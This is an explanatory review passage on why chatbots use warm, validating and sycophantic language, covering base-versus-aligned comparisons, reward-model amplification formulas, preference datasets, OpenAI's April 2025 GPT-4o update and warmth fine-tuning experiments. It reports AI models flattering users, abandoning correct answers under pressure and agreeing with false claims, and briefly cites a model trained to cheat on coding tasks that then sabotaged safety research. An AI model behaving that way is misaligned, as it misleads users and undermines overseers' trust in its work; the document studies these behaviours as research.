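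This result limits the training explanation, because alignment training doesn't seem to have made everything the models write friendlier. The models may offer thanks and reassurance only as an assistant replying to a user, which isn't their role when they continue somebody else's memoir. The comparison has a weakness, though, because the context was not identical. The base models simply continued the text, but the aligned ones tended to answer or summarise it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style.

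The same study shows that a system prompt can strongly affect a model's style even when the weights stay fixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one set of texts with the short instruction and another with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt. The second set was closer in style to the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to the first set. The long prompt came with an extra instruction after each passage, so the system prompt wasn't the only thing that changed.

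Training changes a model's ability to hold a conversation much more than it changes its style. In *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned five sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on 10,000 conversations from each of three collections. GPT-4 scored the models' replies. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the score for taking turns properly from 1.82 to 7.25 and the score for recognising what the user wanted from 1.75 to 7.56. Size mattered less than fine-tuning, since even the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, scored 2.29 for turn-taking after fine-tuning, higher than the largest base model.

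Chen and colleagues doubt that their scores measure separate skills, because the two just mentioned correlated at 0.93 across individual replies. GPT-4 gave both scores in the same answer, and a generally poor reply may have lowered both. The size of the change is still relevant to relational language, because a reply can't comfort the user if it isn't written as an answer to the user. Some of the relational language that appears after fine-tuning may therefore be a by-product of learning to take the assistant's turn, without special training in warmth. Chen and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training isn't necessary for this part of the change.

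Results on social judgement are less consistent. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) tests base and fine-tuned models on nearly 26,000 invented events in which one kind of person does something to another, such as a professor praising a student. It compares the models' judgements with those a sociological theory predicts people would make. Most models relied heavily on who was acting and gave too little weight to the action and the person it affected. Alignment training changed the judgements, but not in any consistent direction.

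*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports little difference between training stages on most of its measures of how power affects language, apart from a slightly stronger effect on pronouns after preference training. Opinions seem to change more. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews earlier work in which aligned models were much worse than base models at predicting people's opinions, and RLHF narrowed the range of opinions that models expressed. None of these studies counted thanks or reassurance. Together with the results on style, they give reason to doubt that alignment training pushes all social behaviour the same way, so a finding about one kind can't be assumed to apply to another.

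### Are base models already sycophantic?

Researchers have tested base models for sycophancy more often than for kindness, and they have disagreed since 2022 about whether base models are sycophantic. That year, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, described a test in which a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion and then asks a question on that subject. One user, Alice, is a language researcher who thinks her field is making remarkable progress. She asks whether the assistant agrees that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track.

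Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's view. This tendency increased with model size but hardly changed with the amount of RLHF, and models with no RLHF also showed it. Perez and colleagues suggested that pretraining was responsible, because internet text contains many conversations, for example on Reddit, between people who already agree.

The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, since nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than small ones. The models that clearly agreed with users were text-davinci-002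 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Leo Gao of OpenAI later ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and found 56.7% agreement.

In the discussion of the post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, readers proposed several explanations for the conflict:

- **The statistic.** Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeable answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often it was the more probable one. Switching to their method gave very similar results.
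- **The wording.** Anthropic's prompt ended with the assistant saying "I believe the best answer is". Adding this raised davinci's figure to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%.
- **Context distillation.** Anthropic's "base" models might already have absorbed the prompt with fourteen polite conversations. Perez replied that the study had not used context distillation.

That leaves differences between the companies' base models, perhaps in their pretraining text, as a likely explanation, but nobody in the discussion could test it. Results from reinforcement learning don't settle the question either. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) followed a 52-billion-parameter model that Perez and colleagues had also studied. During training, the model became more likely to shape its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but showed no clear trend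 in how often it repeated a user's mistake.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two sides may have been measuring different things. The researchers tested thirteen models from five lineages, including base models and versions from several later stages. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each answer letter directly.

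Earlier studies had usually counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this mixes up two quantities: how strongly the user's claim affects the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They define the gap as

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(answer the user suggests)

and the "push" as the amount by which the user's claim reduces the gap. Suppose a claim has a push of 2 on both a base model and its aligned version. If the base model's gap was 1, it changes its answer. If the aligned model's gap was 4, it doesn't, although the claim affected both equally. Aligned models do tend to be more confident, so counting changed answers can make them look less sycophantic than they are.

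Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable person's. But when the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept to it. Every aligned or partly aligned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers held with similar firmness. If the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones.

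This fits a mixed account of where sycophancy comes from. Treating what a person says as evidence helps predict text, so pretraining should teach it. Abandoning an answer because the user is dissatisfied, even though they gave no new information, seems to come from alignment training. Relational language might also come partly from each stage, but multiple-choice letters can't show that, and the models were all small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also mention a study in which base models of three to four billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. They suggest that results differ between studies partly because researchers use different methods to get a base model to take part in a conversation.

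### The examples that get an answer also set its style

The main flaw in most of these comparisons is that a base model usually needs examples to produce a usable answer and tends to copy their tone.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) measured this priming effect in a word-association task. The researchers asked models to list four things that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and counted how many of the answers concerned emotions or other internal states. With the original instructions, which included one example, more than half of the base models' answers were unusable. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt with three examples (for "sympathy", the answers were "hug, friends, joy, sun") and gave it to base and instruction-tuned versions of two models.

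The base models mentioned internal states more often than the tuned ones, at 23.9% against 17.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 22.5% against 17.6% for Qwen3 8B. The figure for people was 32.5%. But when Chlapanis and colleagues chose two of the examples to emphasise one category, the base models' answers moved towards that category by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the tuned models' by about 3 to 4. The choice of examples could therefore shift a base model's answers by as much as the difference between the base and tuned versions.

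Giving both models the same examples doesn't remove the problem, because the base model responds to them about twice as strongly. Without examples, a base model might reassure users in 20% of its replies and its aligned version in 50%, a difference of 30 points. If warm examples add 7 points to the base model's figure and 3.5 to the aligned model's, the measured difference falls to 26.5 points, and if cold examples subtract the same amounts, it rises to 33.5. This is the kind of interaction effect described earlier, and here the measuring method causes it.

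The format of the prompt matters too. When Gemma's tuned version received the original single-example prompt as a chat message, it mentioned internal states in 22.7% of its answers, almost the same as the base model. Comparing each version in the format that suits it would therefore show hardly any difference for Gemma, but a slightly larger difference for Qwen. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. Using the same format for both versions keeps the context constant, but it tests the tuned model outside the kind of conversation in which people normally use it.

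Listing associations is very different from comforting somebody, and priming could be much stronger in chat replies. Llama 2's engagement score rose from 3.23 with plain examples to 4.65 with URIAL, which suggests that priming is stronger there, although URIAL also changed the instructions. Researchers who want to know how relational a base model is should at least vary the tone of the examples and report how much the result changes.

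Yao and colleagues avoided sample conversations by measuring the probabilities of answer letters, but that works only when the answer is a letter. The token-shift method also needs no sample conversations, and it can handle ordinary prose. But it also primes the base model, whose context includes more and more of the aligned model's reply as the test goes on. The two models agree more towards the end of a reply. This may be because alignment training affects later words less, or because the base model by then has enough of the assistant's prose to imitate it. The first token avoids this problem because the base model's context contains only the user's question at that point.

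## Do the ratings used in training reward relational language?

Preference training could make a chatbot relational without anyone intending it. If raters choose the friendlier of two replies slightly more often, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score friendly replies higher. A chatbot trained to earn high scores will then write more of them. The mathematics of this last step is well understood. Whether raters favour relational language is much less clear, because it depends on what the user asked and on which kind of friendliness researchers measure.

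### How a slight preference can grow

A reward model gives each reply a number, *r*. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater's choice between replies A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If raters prefer A 55% of the time, its reward is about 0.2 higher.

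Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL(P₁ ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ is the starting model's probability distribution over replies, P₁ is the new model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

P₁(*y* | *c*) = P₀(*y* | *c*) × exp(*r*(*c*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*c*)

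In this formula, *y* is a reply, *c* is the context, *r*(*c*, *y*) is the reply's reward in that context, and *Z*(*c*) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, except that their β is the inverse of this one.

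Suppose the starting model opens 2% of its replies with a phrase such as "Great question". All the replies with the phrase have one reward, all the others have a lower one, and the gap divided by β is 3. Since e³ is about 20.1, the new probability of the phrase is

(0.02 × 20.1) / (0.02 × 20.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.29

so a phrase that appeared in one reply in fifty now appears in more than one in four. This doesn't require a strong preference. If raters favour the phrase only 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2, and a β of 0.067 is enough to make the ratio 3.

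The result also depends on the starting probability. If a user is distressed and the starting model offers sympathy half the time, the same ratio raises the figure to 95%, a gain of 45 percentage points compared with 27 in the first example. A reward gap that is identical in every context can therefore produce an interaction effect. If the starting model never uses a phrase, no reward can make it appear, because the reward only multiplies the starting probability.

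Real rewards vary within each group of replies, so the difference in average reward may not show which group training will make more common. Suppose every plain reply has a reward of 0, while 90% of relational replies have −0.2 and the other 10% have 1. Relational replies are worse on average. Training with a β of 10 makes them slightly rarer, but a β of 0.25 raises their odds almost sixfold, because a lower β means stronger optimisation, which favours the few replies with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible.

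They also tested the mechanism, though on agreement with false claims rather than kindness. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward.

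The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. Optimisation seems to amplify whatever the reward model scores highly, and on most of these prompts that was a correction.

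### Do people prefer a human-like tone?

HumT, the measure of human-like style mentioned earlier, provides the most direct evidence against the idea that raters always want friendliness. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, calculate it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

HumT(text) = log [ P("He said" or "She said", then the text) / P("It said", then the text) ]

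"Hello!" has a positive score because people usually say it, and computer code has a negative one. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text. As a check, four annotators judged whether samples of chatbot output and web text sounded human-like. They agreed with one another fairly well, and the texts they called human-like had higher average scores.

A sentence such as "I am 30 years old" can sound human without being relational, so Cheng and colleagues built related scores by changing the opening phrases. To measure social closeness, for example, they compared "My friend said" with "The stranger said". In chatbot output, HumT correlated at 0.87 with closeness but only 0.45 with warmth. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because all the scores come from GPT-2's probabilities for the same texts.

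The researchers then applied HumT to five datasets containing more than 400,000 examples, each pairing a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. People chose the preferred replies in four of the datasets, while the fifth, UltraFeedback, used feedback from an AI model. In every dataset, the preferred replies were less human-like on average. They were also less warm and more socially distant. The gap was largest, but still only about 4%, in PRISM, a collection of conversations between people from many countries and more than twenty chatbots. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

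These comparisons hold the prompt constant, but the replies differ in more than tone. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The losing reply begins "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the winning one begins with a way to do it. In another, the losing chatbot claims to be 30 years old. Both losing replies came from weaker models, so people may have been choosing the better answer rather than the cooler tone. The 300-character limit adds to the problem, because a friendly opening takes up much of the text that HumT measures.

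In an experiment called DumT, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one. The resulting model had a lower average HumT score on new prompts. A control model trained on 500 random preference pairs also became less human-like than the original, but by a smaller amount. This was a small test on one model, but it shows that training on ordinary preference data can make a chatbot's tone less human-like, the opposite of what the training explanation usually assumes.

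People compared replies from the DumT model and the original on 500 prompts where the tone differed noticeably. They preferred DumT's reply on 40% of the prompts and the original's on 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some described the original's replies as "friendly" and "engaging", while others liked DumT's for being "less wordy". One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything. The result doesn't support a general preference for or against friendly replies.

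Cheng and colleagues also found that chatbot output is more human-like than ordinary web text, and they attribute the difference to alignment training. The comparison doesn't establish this, because most web pages aren't replies to anybody. A base model continuing a conversation might also sound more human-like than the average page.

### Ratings of compassion, validation and agreement

PRISM's participants rated each reply on a 100-point scale, so researchers can also examine which qualities went with higher ratings. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, using more than 7,500 conversations with 21 models. They used classifiers to estimate the probability that each reply showed qualities such as compassion, reasoning or personal storytelling. They then estimated each quality's effect on ratings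 while holding the others constant.

Kyrychenko and colleagues combined reasoning and nuance into one measure, which mattered most. In their regression, an increase of 0.1 in that measure goes with a score about 13% higher. The same increase goes with a score about 2% higher for compassion and about 6% lower for personal storytelling. (The paper gives larger figures for reasoning because it scales the effect linearly, although the regression uses the logarithm of the score.) The paper also doesn't list compassion among the qualities that predicted which reply ranked first, which is often the only part of the ratings that preference training uses.

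These results fit with HumT's better than they appear to. People gave lower ratings to replies in which a chatbot told personal stories, and HumT scores are highest for texts that use "I" a lot. Both findings could reflect a dislike of chatbots pretending to be people. A chatbot can acknowledge someone's feelings without doing this, and the small positive effect of compassion suggests people don't mind such acknowledgement and may slightly like it.

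The preference for relational language is clearer when the user wants personal advice. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 such requests in three preference datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions. Two of the three datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback, were also among the five in the HumT analysis. People could therefore reward validation when discussing a break-up and brevity when debugging code, and a dataset made up mostly of coding requests would show an overall preference for a less human tone.

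A reward model that learned this distinction perfectly would train a chatbot to be warm only when users welcomed it. A less accurate one might also reward validation where users didn't want it. The context and training explanations would then both be partly right, since the chatbot would have learned from training to respond to context, but would apply that response too widely.

Researchers have studied agreement for longer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Many later papers cite this result as the reason chatbots are sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the question in three datasets. They used a language model to rate each reply on a scale from strongly challenging the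 user's claim to explicitly validating it, and compared the preferred replies with the alternatives.

| Dataset and raters | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, members of the public | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

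Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference for agreeable replies came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. When the user's claim about a moral or personal matter was invalid, the agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The raters and their instructions evidently matter a great deal.

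Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. That is a reasonable description of the raters, but a weak preference can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. A reward model that attributed this entirely to agreeableness would score the more agreeable reply about 0.36 higher. Dividing that gap by a β of 0.12 gives the ratio of 3 used in the example above. An accurate reward model would attribute some of those wins to correctness, so the risk depends on how well the reward model separates agreeableness from correctness.

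### What reward models add

Reward models can favour features that people slightly dislike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines features that can distort preferences, such as flattery and excessive length. These features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but −0.12 with human choices. The averages cover several features, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to flattery, but they show that a chatbot could acquire a habit its raters never favoured.

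Two other studies suggest how this might happen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that sentiment and politeness each had only a weak influence, but could amplify bias in combination with other features. Its models also gave weight to emotional support when judging replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward scores rise the more a reply resembles the style of certain model families, including Llama and Qwen. These families supplied many of the replies in popular preference datasets. If one generation of chatbots tends to open with thanks, a reward model might favour such openings just because they are common in its training data.

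Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this could accidentally encourage agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some criteria equated the value with agreeing with the user. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user's position.

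The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and another on criteria favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap grew with training, as the theory predicts, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000. For supportiveness, it reached 6 points.

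These effects are modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among twenty randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment measured only inappropriate agreement, so a reply that consoled the user while correcting them would not have counted. Later experiments tested more directly whether kindness and agreement occur together by deliberately training models for warmth.

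The source of the ratings can also change other aspects of style. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, trained a reward model on Reddit conversations and used it to fine-tune a chatbot. The chatbot became funnier and more engaging, but its toxicity and bias also shifted in line with the Reddit data. Reddit users, paid annotators and ChatGPT's customers may therefore reward quite different conversational styles.

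### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which user feedback may have made a chatbot too agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

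Giving more weight to user feedback could make training encourage flattery, even if users like flattery no more than before. Suppose the main signal scores flattering replies 0.5 lower than others, while user feedback scores them 0.7 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, flattering replies score 0.26 lower overall, and training discourages them. If the two signals have equal weight, flattering replies score 0.10 higher, and training encourages them.

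Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

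This is good evidence that retraining can make a chatbot noticeably more supportive in a single update, and that users may welcome the result at first. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without that signal. Several other parts of the training had also changed, and Interconnects AI reports that the system prompt had too. The episode also concerns excessive supportiveness. OpenAI's account doesn't explain the everyday thanks and reassurance of the earlier GPT-4o it restored, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

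### Does preference training actually add validation?

With open models, researchers can check each stage of training separately. Yang and colleagues, whose study of base and aligned models is discussed above, ran ELEPHANT on successive versions of three models. The table gives the share of replies to personal advice questions that contained emotional validation. The same judge found such validation in 19.3% of human answers.

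| Model | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies only | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0% | 36.9% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 26.4% | 47.1% | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9% | 43.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% |

The large increase in validation came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised validation slightly in one model and lowered it slightly in the other two. The pattern was similar for posts by people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong, where preference training added 13.6 percentage points for OLMo 3 and subtracted 9.7 for SmolLM3 and 4.5 for Tülu 3.

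The reward formula suggests that preference training could still have made validation more common, even though it was already frequent. A gap-to-β ratio of 3 would have raised SmolLM3's 80% to almost 99%. The actual changes on the advice questions imply ratios of about +0.5 for OLMo 3, −0.3 for SmolLM3 and −0.2 for Tülu 3. These estimates are rough because they treat all validating replies as having the same reward, but the ratios are far too small to make a rare phrase common.

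Yang and colleagues also tested base models, using a plain question-and-answer prompt without the sample replies that can set a base model's tone. Validation appeared in 37–47% of their coherent replies, roughly twice the human rate or more. Apparently, a request for advice can elicit validation from a model before any alignment training. However, most of the base models' replies were incoherent, and the coherent ones may have been unusually relational. The models may also have learned some of this validation from chatbot output in their pretraining text.

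Preference data could still push models towards sycophancy to some extent. Yang and colleagues compared training examples with an internal pattern associated with sycophancy, and in all three model families the preferred replies matched it more closely than the rejected ones. But the examples used for supervised fine-tuning matched it about as closely on average, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many of them as preference training examples.

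These findings suggest that preference training didn't cause most of the validation in these three models, but human preferences could still be an indirect cause. A sizeable part of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training. If raters had made those chatbots more validating, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 could have learned to validate users by imitating them, before their own preference training.

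## What happens when a model is deliberately trained to be warmer or colder?

Most of the emotional validation in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 appeared during supervised fine-tuning, but the models also learned many things besides tone from the examples at that stage. To isolate tone, researchers can rewrite the example replies to sound warmer or colder while keeping their content. Such experiments can prove that training is able to produce relational language, but not that ordinary alignment training produced it in ChatGPT, Claude or any other product, because the developer may have used quite different examples and the tone may have other sources.

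### Changing the tone of the examples

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five already aligned models to sound warmer: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The experiment therefore shows what extra training does to an existing assistant. Lujain Ibrahim also led the study of human-like chatbot behaviours discussed earlier.

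The example replies came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. The researchers sampled equally from six types of exchange, including factual questions, technical requests, advice and refusals, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same.

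The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the wording of those instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we" to build a connection. It also had to keep its additions short and leave code and equations unchanged.

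The researchers measured warmth with a score related to HumT. It compares how probable a text is after "My friend said" (or "lover", "mentor" or "idol") with how probable it is after "The stranger said" (or "enemy", "examiner" or "dictator"). On 1,500 new prompts, all five models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer. The researchers used the versions from the end of the second pass for their other tests. Fewer than 4,000 example replies, each used twice, were therefore enough to change the tone of models as different as Llama 8B and GPT-4o.

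The warmth score is a good check that the training worked, but it closely matches the training goal. GPT-4o was told to write like a friend, and the score measures whether a text sounds like something a friend said. It doesn't count how often a model thanked or reassured anyone. The article also reports warmth averaged over all prompt types, so it doesn't show whether warmth increased as much in answers about code as in personal advice.

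The sample replies in the preprint contain plenty of relational language. Asked for a word that can mean both a musical instrument and a quarter bottle of champagne, the warm Llama 8B began "That's a fun one!" and later said it was glad the user had shared the question. (It answered "flute", but the correct answer is "piccolo".) However, the preprint shows only the question, and in some tests the user also said something personal, so a personal remark might have prompted part of the reply.

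The researchers also trained colder versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They used the same conversations but had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, including every "we", "us" and "together". They trained the open models with the same settings for the warm and cold versions, but used a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o because its training was less stable.

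The cold models separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of the examples' tone. If fine-tuning on conversations made models friendlier whatever the tone, fine-tuning on cold examples would also make them friendlier. But the article compares the cold and warm models mainly on accuracy, and its warmth curves cover only the warm models.

The article's follow-up tests don't include a model trained on the original ShareGPT replies, which were real ChatGPT replies of the kind other developers have used as training examples. That model would have been the most useful comparison for explaining an ordinary chatbot's tone, because it would show how much relational language comes from imitating such a chatbot.

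### Side effects on accuracy and agreement

Training the models to be warmer also made them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', although the article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the difference was 11 points, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

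A loss of general ability doesn't seem to explain this, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama 8B on the knowledge test. Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to explain it either, since the cold models were also fine-tuned and ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.

The training examples were supposed to change only the style of the replies. The extra agreement may have come from errors GPT-4o introduced when it made the replies warmer, and the researchers checked only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages. But GPT-4o also wrote the cold replies, and training on those didn't have the same effect.

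A second possibility is that the models had already learned to associate warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models could have learned this association from human writing during pretraining. They could also have learned it from earlier preference training. According to the persona selection model, a model trained on one behaviour also picks up other traits of the sort of character who would behave that way. For example, Marks and colleagues describe how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. Similarly, training a model to talk like the user's closest friend may also make it reluctant to tell them they are wrong.

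The warm models' errors also depended on context. When the user expressed sadness before asking the question, the average gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. This is an interaction effect of about 4.5 points, although both models in this comparison have had alignment training. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

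Individual models differed widely from the average. On questions without a stated wrong belief, the preprint reports that the original Llama 70B was 78.5% accurate when users didn't express sadness and 78.6% accurate when they did, while the warm version fell from 73.7% to 67.1%. Llama 8B and Qwen 32B followed the same pattern, but the warm GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with sad users, and the warm Mistral Small improved by almost 5 points. Training for warmth can therefore change how strongly a model reacts to a user's mood, but it doesn't do so reliably. These figures measure accuracy, so the amount of relational language may have followed a different pattern.

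### Asking for warmth in the system prompt

A developer can ask a model for warmth in its context instead of changing its weights. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o, with a system prompt containing much the same instructions GPT-4o had followed to rewrite the replies. Accuracy again tended to fall, but less sharply and less consistently than after fine-tuning.

The table gives the preprint's figures for two of the models. Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original model without the prompt.

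| Model and user's message | Warm system prompt | Warm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, plain question | +4.4 | −4.8 |
| Llama 70B, sad user | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Llama 70B, wrong belief | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Llama 70B, sad user with wrong belief | −3.7 | −10.2 |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | −4.1 | −9.7 |
| Qwen 32B, sad user | −5.1 | −20.8 |
| Qwen 32B, wrong belief | −9.3 | −13.2 |
| Qwen 32B, sad user with wrong belief | −10.3 | −27.5 |

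The warm prompt made Llama 70B more accurate on plain questions. The user's sadness also had less effect with the prompt than after fine-tuning, shifting the accuracy change by 2.4 points rather than 6.7 for Llama, and by 1.0 rather than 11.2 for Qwen.

The main article gives no warmth scores for the prompted models, so we can't conclude that fine-tuning a model to be warm has deeper effects than prompting it to be warm. If the prompted models' replies were less warm than those of the fine-tuned models, that difference alone could explain the smaller effects. A fair comparison would first match the two groups for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that a prompt with more examples might have a different effect. Their prompt contained only instructions, and in tests of URIAL by Zhao, Andriushchenko and their co-workers, the sample answers influenced a base model much more than the written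 rules did.

A user who saw only the replies of a Llama model prompted to be affectionate might reasonably assume that Meta had trained it to be that way. But a prompted model returns to its previous tone when the developer removes the system prompt, while a fine-tuned model keeps its new tone even when nothing in the context prompts it.

The two methods also overlap. GPT-4o produced the warm training replies only because it was prompted to be warm. Fine-tuning then taught five models to write in that style without the prompt, which is a looser version of the context distillation described earlier.

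The effect of context also depends on fine-tuning. A system prompt works on these models partly because alignment training taught them to follow instructions. The same prompt might have little effect on a base model, which could just continue the list of instructions. The results from prompted models therefore show what context can do after alignment training, but not how warm a base model would be in an ordinary conversation.

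### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy warm replies. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for the effect of its replies, without specifying their wording. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model with 7 billion parameters.

The model talks to a simulated user, played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden goal, such as wanting sincere praise or practical advice. After each reply, it updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes its next message. The conversation ends after at most ten turns, or earlier if the score reaches zero. The reward for the whole conversation is

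reward = final emotion score / 100

so a conversation that leaves the simulated user at 80 earns 0.8. Training then makes the replies that led to high rewards more likely.

The researchers tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without a step in which the model writes out its thoughts before replying. They tested the four trained models on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user. The original model scored 13.3. The best version, trained with PPO and the thinking step, scored 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The other three scored between 61.7 and 72.0.

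Good advice could also improve someone's mood, so a higher emotion score doesn't necessarily mean more relational language. Wang and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the model's replies throughout training. Praise and "deep empathy", which includes restating the user's problem and recognising unspoken feelings, became much more common. In the best version, deep empathy increased about eightfold, while advice remained rare. Without the thinking step, models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Here, reinforcement learning produced the sort of reassurance that people notice in chatbots.

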